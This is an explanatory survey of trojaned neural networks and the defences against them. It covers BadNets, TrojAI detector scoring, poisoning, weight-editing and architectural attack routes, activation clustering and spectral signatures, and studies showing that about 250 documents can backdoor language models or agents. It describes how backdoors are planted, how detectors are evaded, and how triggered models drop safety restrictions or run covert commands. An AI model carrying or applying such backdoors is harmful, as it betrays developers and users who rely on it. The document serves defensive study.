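# Detecting and defending against trojaned neural networks, from training to live use

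## What a trojaned neural network is

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers on a set of examples. Engineers rarely choose a weight by hand, and they can't tell from the finished weights what the network will do with a new input, so an attacker can hide unwanted behaviour in them. In a trojaned (or backdoored) network, an attacker has planted a target behaviour that occurs when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. On all other inputs, the network works as its owner expects.

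### A stop sign and a yellow square

The standard example is from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The researchers took an ordinary network for recognising road signs in pictures from a car-mounted camera, and 8,612 images of US stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They copied some of the images, put a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on the sign in each copy, and added the copies to the training set with the altered stop signs labelled as speed-limit signs. Adding chosen examples to training data in this way is called poisoning. The resulting network recognised ordinary signs about as well as before, but classified a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign.

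It also worked outdoors. The researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the picture a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They made sure no cars were about, and took the note off afterwards.)

A trojaned network's clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Here it averaged 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network of the same design. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour occurs, here 90.3%.

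Why would a buyer not notice? Gu and colleagues assume a customer who keeps back some labelled pictures, runs the delivered network on them and accepts it if its accuracy reaches some minimum *a*. Write *P*(*x*) = 1 if picture *x* contains the trigger and *P*(*x*) = 0 if it doesn't. The attacker then needs two things:

- accuracy of at least *a* on the customer's pictures;
- for pictures with *P*(*x*) = 1, an answer that differs from the one an honest network would give.

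The customer doesn't know the trigger, so *P*(*x*) = 0 for all of the customer's pictures. A test on these pictures checks only the first condition, however many there are.

The small loss of clean accuracy doesn't help the customer much either. On a test of 1,000 pictures, 0.7 of a percentage point is seven pictures, and chance alone would typically move a score near 90% by about one point. The customer also has no matching network without the trojan to compare with. With a picture of a flower as the trigger instead, the trojaned network scored 90.2%, slightly better than the network without the trojan. In the yellow-square network, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, but accuracy on warning signs rose, and a customer who sees only the finished network has little reason to suspect sabotage from either figure.

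### Scoring a detector

Accuracy tests don't reveal trojans, so defenders build detectors, whose performance has to be measured separately. A detector's false positive rate is the share of clean models it flags, or of clean inputs if it inspects inputs instead. Most detectors give each model a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold that the defender sets. Lowering the threshold catches more trojans but also causes more false alarms.

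ROC-AUC, usually called AUC, measures a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of trojaned models caught against the false positive rate, and it equals the chance that a random trojaned model scores higher than a random clean one. Suppose two trojaned sign classifiers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a trojaned model with a clean one, and the trojaned model scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.0.

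TrojAI, a US research programme on trojan detection, came to use AUC as its main measure. The intelligence research agency IARPA announced the programme in 2019, and the standards agency NIST ran its tests. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that an earlier measure penalised detectors for badly calibrated probabilities even when they classified the models correctly. AUC avoids this problem but doesn't account for how rare trojans are. About half of the models in TrojAI's test sets had a trojan. If only one model in a thousand has one, a detector with a 5% false positive rate will flag about 50 clean models for every trojaned one, even if it catches every trojan.

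### Other triggers, other targets

A trigger can be as simple as a yellow square. The TrojAI test team also built image triggers that worked only on one class of object, only in one part of the picture or only in one colour, and some that were a colour filter over the whole image, with no patch to find. In text, a trigger can be a word, a phrase or even a topic. The attacker wants the trigger to be rare in normal use, because setting it off by accident would reveal the trojan. Reese and colleagues describe a trade-off in which odd strings of words are specific but conspicuous, while common idioms go unnoticed but also appear in innocent sentences.

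Language models widened the range of target behaviours far more than the range of triggers, because they can produce any text, while a sign classifier can only give a wrong label. A trojaned language model might suggest insecure code or drop its safety restrictions when its input contains a planted phrase. In the sleeper-agents study, a model's behaviour depended on the year given in the prompt. One TrojAI model answered the user's question correctly and then moved into an advertisement for a fictional product, often one that was not in its training data.

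Agents are language models connected to tools so that they can act, and their target behaviour can be a command. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives the example of deleting all the files in a directory, and notes that the trigger may be in the user's instruction or in the agent's surroundings, such as a particular file in a folder. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes a target behaviour that is a correctly formed request to use a tool, which the surrounding software carries out like any other. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises an early demonstration, BadAgent, on operating-system, web-browsing and shopping tasks. The agents took the covert action more than 85% of the time when triggered, and never on clean inputs. However, the main experiments poisoned half of the data for the agents' final round of training,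 which is far more than most attackers could expect to poison.

### Three ways in

An attacker can plant a trojan in a network by tampering with its training data, its weights or its architecture, which is the arrangement of operations the network applies to its input.

Poisoned data is the most studied route. The attacker needs no access to the model and can succeed by poisoning a small share of the training data. Reese and colleagues cite successful attacks that poisoned 1% of it, and in some settings 0.005%. In "clean-label" attacks, the attacker alters the examples but keeps their labels correct, so a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong.

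An attacker with access to the model can insert a backdoor by editing the weights directly, without poisoning the training data. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, did this on four datasets and four network designs, with an attack success rate above 96% in every case. They argue that direct editing gives an attacker more freedom than poisoning does, and they used that freedom to evade many of the defences of the time.

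The third route adds a hidden branch to the architecture, which overrides the normal result when the trigger appears, and leaves the data and weights unchanged. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) shows that this kind of trojan can survive retraining from scratch. The experimenters prepared three image classifiers, one trojaned by each route, all with an ASR above 90%. Acting as the defender, they then wiped the weights and retrained each network on a different task, recognising faces. This removed the trojans from poisoned data and edited weights, but the architectural one survived, and its network identified every face as Will Smith when the trigger was present. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, report a similar comparison on a larger image collection, where the ASR after retraining was 96.2% for an architectural trojan and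 under 2% for a BadNets-style one.

Reese and colleagues left architectural trojans out of TrojAI because a buyer can compare the delivered design with the published one, and any deviation needs explaining. That is sensible if somebody makes the comparison and knows what to look for. But Childress and colleagues cite a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted branch. They also point out that a compromised compiler (the software that translates a model for particular hardware) can add a branch after the review.

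Which routes are open depends on who the attacker is:

| Attacker | Training data | Weights | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier, or owner of a website that developers scrape | Yes | No | No |
| Contractor who trains the model | Yes | Yes | If the client doesn't check the design |
| Uploader to a public model repository | Yes | Yes | If the user doesn't check the design |
| Supplier of a compiler or conversion tool | No | In principle | Yes |
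| Insider at the developer or the hosting company | With access | With access | With access |

The insider row is based mostly on inference, because the cases that Reese and colleagues list are largely thefts of code and trade secrets. In the case closest to a trojan, an intern at ByteDance sabotaged the training of models, according to a press report.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), notes that after planting the trojan, an attacker still has to get the trigger to the model once it is in service. If the trigger is a sticker on a sign, for example, someone has to put the sticker there.

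### What looks like a trojan and isn't

Trojans have three close relatives that produce similar behaviour in models nobody has tampered with.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a clean model gets it wrong. The attacker starts from the finished model and searches for a change that works, whereas with a trojan the attacker picks the change first and trains the model to respond to it. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs. Some adversarial changes are universal, meaning that a single pattern causes errors on many different images. A defender who looks for trojans by searching for a small patch that makes a network mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs may therefore well find one in a clean network.

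A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model past the restrictions its developer put on it. Anyone with access to the model can try to write one. Researchers have also found jailbreaks by automatic search, including strings that work when added to almost any request and that carry over from one model to another. An attacker who poisons training data can plant a phrase with the same effect. A defender who searches for strings that unlock forbidden answers can therefore find both kinds and be unable to tell them apart by looking at them.

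Ordinary errors can also look like trojans. For example, a clean classifier might read a quarter of faded stop signs as speed-limit signs because its training data included too few of them. From outside, that looks like a trojan with fading as its trigger. A real trigger-like weakness that a clean model has picked up by accident is called a "natural trojan". Reese and colleagues write that false positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI and that many of them were just misclassifications. The test team tried to make its models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples so that the real trojans would stand out, but the competing teams still had to build filters for false positives.

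A trojan differs from these three in that somebody put it there, which a detector can't observe if it has only the finished model. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. A detector therefore has to assume something, for instance that the trigger is small or that it is the strongest feature in the data, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

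Malicious code packed into a model file is ordinary malware rather than a trojan in the network's weights. It can run when somebody loads the file, it attacks the computer, and it needs no trigger in the network's input. A security scanner can look for this code without testing how the network behaves. A trojan in the weights consists only of numbers among millions of others, so there is no code for the scanner to find.

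Malware of this kind has turned up in public model repositories. As of January 2026, Reese and colleagues knew of no hidden triggers in real use, and TrojAI's detectors had found no coordinated attack among the repository models they examined. A commercial scanner has labelled some public files as containing architectural backdoors, but Childress and colleagues call these suspicious rather than confirmed, because no public analysis has shown that anyone can activate the dormant branches. How reassuring this is depends on how good the detectors are, since a missed trojan would produce the same result as no trojan.

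## How the work is divided between build time and run time

A network often passes through several organisations before anyone uses it, and each can see different things. Build time is everything before the model enters service, and run time is when it answers live inputs. In the table below, the first five stages are build time and the last is run time.

The right-hand column uses the roles in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard. A developer creates or adapts a model, a system operator puts it to use, and a data custodian controls the data and the permissions to use it. One organisation can hold several roles. For example, a company that downloads a model and fine-tunes it (trains it a little further on its own data) is both a developer and an operator.

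| Stage | What the defender can see | What the defender can do on an alarm | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Examples, labels and their sources, but no model yet | Drop the suspect examples or the whole source | Data custodian and developer |
| Training | The data, the code and the model as it learns | Stop, remove the suspect data and train again | Developer |
| Receipt of a finished model | Weights and architecture, usually some clean test inputs, rarely the training data | Reject the model, test it further or try to remove the trojan | System operator, with the developer's help |
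| Conversion and fine-tuning | The model before and after the change, and any new data | Return to the earlier version and repeat the step | Whoever makes the change |
| Deployment | The whole system, including the model's tools and permissions | Delay the launch or restrict what the model can do | System operator |
| Operation | Live inputs and outputs, and sometimes the model's internal activations | Refuse or alter the input, block the output, withdraw the model | System operator, with the developer's help |

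Acting on an alarm generally takes more work or causes more disruption at later stages. A developer can easily drop a suspect batch of pictures before training, but may have to retrain the network if the alarm comes afterwards. An operator who withdraws a model from service interrupts everyone who relies on it.

A customer who rents a model over the internet usually sees only its inputs and outputs, so they can't scan the weights and have to trust the provider to handle the earlier stages.

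After detecting an attack at run time, a defender can also trace it to the training examples responsible, a process that Vassilev and colleagues describe as "poison forensics" in NIST's taxonomy. This works only if someone kept track of the data. ETSI's standard requires developers to record where they got public training data, because they are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

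### One question per model, one per request

A build-time detector has to decide once whether a model is trojaned, without knowing what the trigger is. For the road-sign network in the BadNets experiment, a search would have to cover yellow squares, flowers and any other mark that an attacker might put on a sign, and in a clean network there would be no trigger to find. A run-time defence has to decide at every request whether the input is activating a trojan. During an attack that uses the yellow square, the square is in the picture that the defence is inspecting.

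This difference also matters in theory. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed how to plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. In one construction, the trigger works like a digital signature that only the attacker can produce, so a defender has no practical way to find an input that triggers the backdoor by testing the model. For some kinds of model, even a defender with full access to the weights can't tell the backdoored version from a clean one.

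Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore studied the run-time question instead. They set it up as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function *f*, which answers yes or no, and the distribution from which ordinary inputs come.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x\** from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a trojaned function *f\**, which disagrees with *f* on the trigger and on at most a small fraction *ε* of ordinary inputs.
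4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary input or *f\** with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can often win. They collect the suspect function's answers to a small sample of ordinary inputs and use these to predict its answer to the input being checked. Because the altered function *f\** agrees with the clean function *f* almost everywhere, a small sample probably contains no altered answers, so the prediction tends to match *f*. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if more than half of the predictions differ from the suspect function's actual answer.

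The defender's chance of error grows in proportion to *dε*, where *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The defence is reliable only if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*. For a network with millions of weights, *d* can also be in the millions, so the altered answers would have to be extremely rare.

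The result assumes that the trigger is chosen at random, whereas real attackers choose their own. Christiano and colleagues included this condition because hiding a backdoor would otherwise be too easy. They also show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for every function that a circuit of moderate size can compute, and neural networks can compute such functions too. Having the trigger can therefore make detection possible where inspecting the model alone would fail, but it doesn't guarantee that a practical method exists.

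### Access, time and the price of an error

Most build-time detectors need the weights, and many also need clean examples or a collection of models already known to be clean or trojaned. NIST's taxonomy describes one detector that is itself a classifier, and its designers have to train thousands of models before it can classify a new one. But a build-time detector can run for hours on a model, because no user is waiting for an answer. Trigger inversion reconstructs the trigger from the finished model. Reese and colleagues found it more powerful than analysing the weights alone, but its computing needs make it less suitable for real-time use.

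Some run-time defences need only the input and the output, while others also read the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes. Both kinds have to work quickly, and they add computing time to every request. A check that takes a twentieth of a second uses about 14 hours of computing per million requests.

A false alarm at build time can lead the buyer to discard a clean model, while a miss lets the attacker use the trigger for as long as the model is in service. At run time, a false alarm usually blocks one answer to one user, and a miss lets one triggered input through.

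One missed trigger may be enough to do serious damage, though, if the model is an agent that can delete files. Attackers may also be able to try again. If a filter misses 10% of triggered inputs, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of getting at least one through. But when the filter catches a triggered input, the defender gets a sample of the trigger and good evidence that the model is trojaned, provided somebody recognises it among the false alarms.

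### Counting the false alarms

Suppose 1 model in 1,000 is trojaned, and a scanner detects 90% of trojaned models with a 5% false positive rate. Among 100,000 models, 100 are trojaned, and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. Of the 5,085 flagged models, only about 1 in 57 is trojaned.

In general, if a share *p* of models is trojaned, the scanner detects a share *t* of those, and its false positive rate is *f*, then the share of flagged models that are really trojaned is

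*tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

In this example, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for half of the flagged models to be trojaned. Demonstrating such a low rate would take thousands of clean models, but the largest test set in TrojAI held 504 models, including trojaned ones.

Nobody knows the real value of *p*. It is presumably low for models from well-known developers and higher for an anonymous upload whose name imitates a popular model's. If 1 in 10 such uploads were trojaned, two-thirds of the same scanner's flags would be correct. So a buyer can interpret a scanner's result better by considering where the model came from.

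The defender could also run a quick analysis of the weights on every model and use trigger inversion only on the ones it flags. If trigger inversion had the same error rates as the weight analysis and its errors were independent, it would flag 81 of the 90 trojaned models again, and about 250 of the 4,995 clean ones. About one in four of the models flagged twice would be trojaned. However, the two tests together would miss 19 trojaned models, compared with 10 for the first test alone.

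After the first scan alone, 10 of the 94,915 models that passed are trojaned, or about 1 in 9,500. For the buyer, that is a real improvement on the 1 in 1,000 rate before the scan, but most of the reassurance comes from trojans being rare to begin with.

The same arithmetic applies to requests at run time. A filter with a 1% false positive rate flags 10,000 of every million clean requests. If an attacker adds ten triggered requests to that million and the filter catches nine, about 1 flag in 1,100 is correct, and if the model has no trojan, every flag is a false alarm.

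One person would need about four working weeks to review 10,000 flags at a minute each, so the usual response has to be automatic. The system can refuse the input (sample rejection) or alter it so that any trigger stops working (input purification). False alarms accumulate when an agent takes many steps to complete a task. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of clean tasks would be flagged at least once.

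### When two stages miss the same trojans

Suppose a build-time scan misses 10% of trojans and a run-time filter misses 10% of triggered inputs. The share of attacks that get past both is 1% only if the errors are independent, meaning that the filter does as well on the trojans the scan missed as on all the others.

Suppose an attacker triggers each of 1,000 trojaned image classifiers once. The trigger is a small patch in 900 of them and a colour filter over the whole picture in the other 100. Two defences each miss 10 of the patches and 90 of the colour filters, so each has a miss rate of 10%. Even if their errors are independent within each type of trigger, about 81 of the colour filters and almost none of the patches get past both defences, which makes the combined miss rate about 8%. If both defences missed exactly the same 100 trojans, the combined miss rate would be 10%, and the second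 defence would catch nothing that the first had missed.

Build-time and run-time defences can rely on similar assumptions about the trigger, so an attacker who departs from a shared assumption may get past both stages. According to NIST, researchers designed most trojan defences for image classifiers with fixed trigger patterns. Triggers that depend on meaning, or that change with the input, would challenge both trigger reconstruction and model inspection. At run time, Reese and colleagues describe a sample-rejection method by the company Peraton that becomes more accurate when its users assume a particular kind of trigger, such as a photo filter instead of a coloured shape.

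Two defences can also fail together because they are built from similar models. NIST warns that language models that screen for harmful prompts and answers may fail in the same cases as the model they monitor. A screening model adapted from the same trojaned original could plausibly carry the same trojan, though NIST's warning isn't about trojan detectors.

Attackers can also adapt to a public scanner by running it on their own trojaned models and releasing only the ones that pass. The scanner's real miss rate could then be far above the 10% that its designers measured, and the run-time filter would have to catch the trojans that are hardest to find.

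A second stage adds the most protection when it works on a different principle from the first. For example, restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage regardless of what the trigger looks like. NIST suggests treating models as untrusted components and designing applications so that an attacker who controls a model's output can do less harm.

### Why TrojAI began with finished models

TrojAI concentrated on the third row of the table, the receipt of a finished model. IARPA's *TrojAI* programme page explains that developers increasingly train on vast public datasets that nobody can practically secure or monitor, and that many start from someone else's published model. Reese and colleagues add that developers who reuse models can often see little or nothing of the original training. The programme therefore mostly excluded the search for poisoned training data, and its early rounds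 tested only whether a detector could tell trojaned models from clean ones.

Reese and colleagues write that throwing away a valuable model because it failed the test was often impractical. A second phase, which began in 2022, added mitigation, and in 2024 the test team ran rounds on repairing image classifiers and language models. Reese and colleagues also cite work by Goldwasser and others as evidence that mitigation could avoid some of the difficulties of detection. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without being able to detect it.

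Applying mitigation to a clean model sacrifices some accuracy with no benefit, and applying it to a trojaned model may only make the target behaviour rarer or milder. Mitigation also extended TrojAI's work partly into run time. Of the three kinds that Reese and colleagues describe, sample rejection and input purification act on live inputs, and only model correction changes the model itself. They conclude by advising organisations to combine checks on data and on a model's origin with run-time filtering and continuous monitoring.

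### What official guidance requires

Official documents cover both build time and run time but divide the work differently. NIST's taxonomy is a reference work, so it imposes no duties. It sorts attacks first by what the attacker wants to compromise, such as a system's availability, integrity or privacy, and then by details such as whether the attack comes during training or after deployment. Its defences against trojans mostly apply at build time, such as cleaning the training data, reconstructing triggers and inspecting the model. For generative models, it adds that ordinary vulnerability scanning of model files isn't enough, and it mentions detecting and counteracting triggers at run time as one proposed approach.

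The ETSI standard does set requirements, in five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. It uses "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, and the difference matters for trojans:

- Developers shall publish cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that let a recipient check that a file is the one the developer released.
- Developers and operators shall re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use.
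- Developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again.
- Operators shall log what the system and its users do, but they only should analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour.
- Both should monitor the system's internal states where this would help with security.

An operator can therefore meet the run-time requirements by keeping records, without checking them for triggers. The build-time requirements are firmer, but none calls for a trojan test. Repeating an ordinary accuracy evaluation wouldn't have exposed the trojaned road-sign network, and a hash can show only that nobody changed the file after the developer published it.

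Wired-Gov, a public-sector news service, reports that this standard builds on the UK government's code of practice and on joint guidelines from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US agency CISA. It also reports that the UK will update its code to match the standard.

CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) announces advice from the US National Security Agency and its partners, including the UK centre, for organisations that deploy and operate AI systems built by someone else. These organisations' work begins at the stage in the table's third row, as it does for TrojAI's buyers.

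The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) gives more specific advice on hidden triggers, in guidance that the same US and UK agencies co-signed. It advises organisations to validate a model when they retrieve it and then monitor it continuously, because unusual outputs could indicate a backdoor. It also recommends performance tests, because unexpected results can indicate poisoning. Such tests may help against crude poisoning, but not against a well-made trojan.

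The guidance also warns that it can be hard to verify how well AI security tools work, and advises users to assess the tools for themselves. For a trojan scanner, this would mean assembling a large set of clean and trojaned models, which few buyers could do.

### The same words as product labels

Security vendors often use "build time" and "run time" differently. To them, build-time protection may mean red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model with hostile prompts before its release. Run-time protection may mean filtering prompts and answers. Cisco, for example, recommends real-time detection of prompt injection, which is text written to override a language model's instructions.

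Both measures address attacks that also work on clean models, and either may miss a trojan. A red team sees the target behaviour only if one of its prompts contains the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are a trillion such sequences, so a million different random ones would have a one-in-a-million chance of including the trigger.

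A prompt filter looks for text that resembles an attack, but a trigger can be a common idiom or a mention of the year. An output filter may catch a trojan that makes the model produce forbidden text, because that text is visible whatever caused it. It's less likely to catch slightly insecure code, or a road-sign classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed limit, since that label is a normal output for the classifier. A buyer worried about trojans should therefore ask whether anyone has tested the product on trojaned models, and with which kinds of trigger.

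## Screening the training data and guarding the model file

Poisoned examples are easy to remove before training but hard to find. Nobody can read billions of words of training text, and a person checking labels will miss clean-label poison, so researchers have looked for traces of poisoning that a program can measure.

Two well-known methods from 2018 look for poisoned examples in a network's internal representations rather than in the raw data. The defender first trains a network on the full dataset, poison included, then removes the examples whose representations look suspicious and trains again.

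### Activation clustering

In the road-sign attack, the trojaned network gives the answer "speed limit" both to real speed-limit signs and to stop signs with a yellow square, but for different reasons. With a real speed-limit sign it responds to the features of that sign. With a poisoned picture it responds to the features of a stop sign plus the square. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that this difference should be visible in the network's activations. Their method has six steps:

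1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the answer.
3. Group the records by label.
4. Compress each record to about ten numbers, because distances between points are less informative when each point has thousands of coordinates.
5. Split each label's records into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns every point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the assignment settles.
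6. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean label. The quickest way to tell whether a label is poisoned is to compare the cluster sizes. Clean labels tended to split roughly in half, while in a poisoned label the smaller cluster's share of the examples matched the share that was poisoned. A defender can also compute a silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. The slowest test, and the most reliable in these experiments, is to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the removed examples. If it classifies most of the "speed-limit signs" as stop signs, their labels were wrong.

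With 10% of a collection of handwritten digits poisoned, the clustering separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The same method made no mistakes on road signs with 15% or 33% of a class poisoned, or on film reviews with 10% poisoned. The quicker ways of judging the clusters did less well. Cluster sizes were nearly the same for a class of warning signs that was 30% poison (split 29 to 71) and a clean class of digits (split 30 to 70). The silhouette score for the warning signs was 0.09 with or without the poison.

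All of these experiments poisoned at least 10% of the class. On the road signs, the attack failed when 10% or less of the class was poisoned, so there was no trojan to detect.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give every example a score instead of sorting examples into clusters. After training on the suspect data, the defender does the following for each label:

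1. Take the vector of activations *R*(*x*) that each example *x* produces in a late layer, and subtract the label's average vector *R̄*.
2. Find the direction *v* in which the resulting vectors vary most (their top singular vector).
3. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction: *τ*(*x*) = ((*R*(*x*) − *R̄*) · *v*)².
4. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks an attacker could have planted.

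The defender then retrains from scratch on the remaining examples. The method works because a small group that lies far from the rest, all on the same side, increases the data's spread in that direction. Suppose that along *v*, 95 clean examples sit at 0 and 5 poisoned ones at 10. The average is 0.5, so each clean example scores 0.25 and each poisoned one about 90.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, and added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. In most runs, ten or fewer of these remained after the removal step. In the worst of the main results, 57 of 250 poisoned pictures of planes stayed in the "bird" class, but the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. A network trained on clean data misread 1.2% of the same pictures as birds. To remove at most 250 poisoned images, the defender discards 375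 images from each class, or 3,750 in all. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed.

Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the scores separate the two groups reliably. If a share *ε* of the examples is poisoned, and *σ*² is the largest variance of either group in any direction, it is enough that the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least

6*σ*² / *ε*.

To meet this condition, the averages have to be further apart when the poison is rarer, about 11*σ* with 5% poison and about 110*σ* with 0.05%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work with less separation.

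### Where the two methods fail

Within a year, an attack using correctly labelled poisoned images defeated spectral signatures. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The test specified which class to examine and let the method flag 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it found no poisoned ones. Picking 135 images at random would have found about 17. The attack had mixed the internal representations of the poisoned images with those of the clean ones, so there was no separate group for the method to find.

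Clustering also separates poisoned from clean examples poorly when the trigger is a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021). Tran and colleagues had removed most single-pixel poison from CIFAR-10, so a subtle trigger doesn't defeat every method that uses activations. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that silhouette scores couldn't separate clean sets of images from sets that included triggers for natural trojans, and many of the clean sets scored higher. A high silhouette score is therefore weak evidence of poisoning unless the defender knows how clean data of the same kind scores.

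The early experiments also poisoned more data than attackers need to. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that poisoning 1% of the data gave every attack it tested on models that process program code a 100% success rate.

Both methods also sort examples by label, but the web text that developers use to pretrain a language model has no labels. A developer can have another language model read the documents instead. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda write in *GhostBusters* (2026) that this can work well when the unwanted behaviour is obvious from the documents, but that finding the cause is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset.

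### Two hundred and fifty documents

Until 2025, researchers usually described the strength of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data. That was reassuring for large models, because even 0.1% of an enormous collection is a lot of text for an attacker to plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested the assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the data. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights), using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set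 and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

The attack aimed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The experimenters measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model, when it was trained on the standard amount, and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

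The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model to stop refusing requests when a trigger appeared, the attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Gibberish is a simple target behaviour, though, and is of little use to an attacker. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They didn't train the pretrained models further to turn them into assistants, and in a separate experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened the trojan. So the study didn't show whether an attacker could plant a more useful behaviour that would last until the model was in use.

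Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on the earlier study, tested this on agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, aiming to make the models run an attacker's command, then trained them on clean data to work at a computer's command line. With 0.1% of the text poisoned and an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the triggered prompts. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%.

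They also reduced the poison for the rare-string trigger to 2,500 documents. In a single training run, the largest model then issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. The gibberish study produced a far stronger trojan with a tenth as many documents, so 250 isn't a universal threshold. All three sizes of model were trained on the same amount of text, so this experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their percentage of the training data matters more.

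*SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned an agent in 161 training runs, varying the number of poisoned and clean examples independently. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working trojan, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Adding clean data didn't help the defender. The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs seems to depend on the behaviour and the stage of training, but it grew little or not at all with the dataset in both studies that varied the amount of clean data separately.

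### Screening for a count instead of a share

Suppose 250 documents in a collection of 100 million are poisoned. A spot check of 10,000 random documents has about a 2.5% chance of including any of them. A supplier who guarantees that less than 0.01% of the collection is bad could still deliver almost 10,000 poisoned documents. If the collection doubles, the same guarantee allows twice as many, although the attacker needs no more than before.

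The developer has to reduce the number of poisoned documents below what the attack needs. In the gibberish experiments, 250 documents were enough and 100 weren't, so a filter that caught 60% of the 250 would have left too few for the attack to work. But an attacker who expects a filter can plant more. The filter would have to catch 96% of 2,500 documents, or 99.6% of 25,000. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters must catch almost all of the poison (near-perfect recall). They also found that the most effective poison in their experiments was ordinary prose, which gives a filter little to recognise.

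False alarms do less harm when a developer filters training data than when someone scans finished models. A filter with a 1% false positive rate would discard a million of the 100 million documents, and the model would probably be no worse. The developer can also limit the number of poisoned documents, for instance by capping how many documents come from any one website, although an attacker can spread the poison over many sites. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight.

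Checking each batch of data separately can miss poisoned examples that have a stronger effect once they are mixed with clean data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks that all began with the same unusual instruction. Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time when it received that instruction, about as often as before the training. When they mixed the same kind of examples with clean ones, so that only 20% were poisoned, the rate rose to 16%. The rate without the instruction didn't change.

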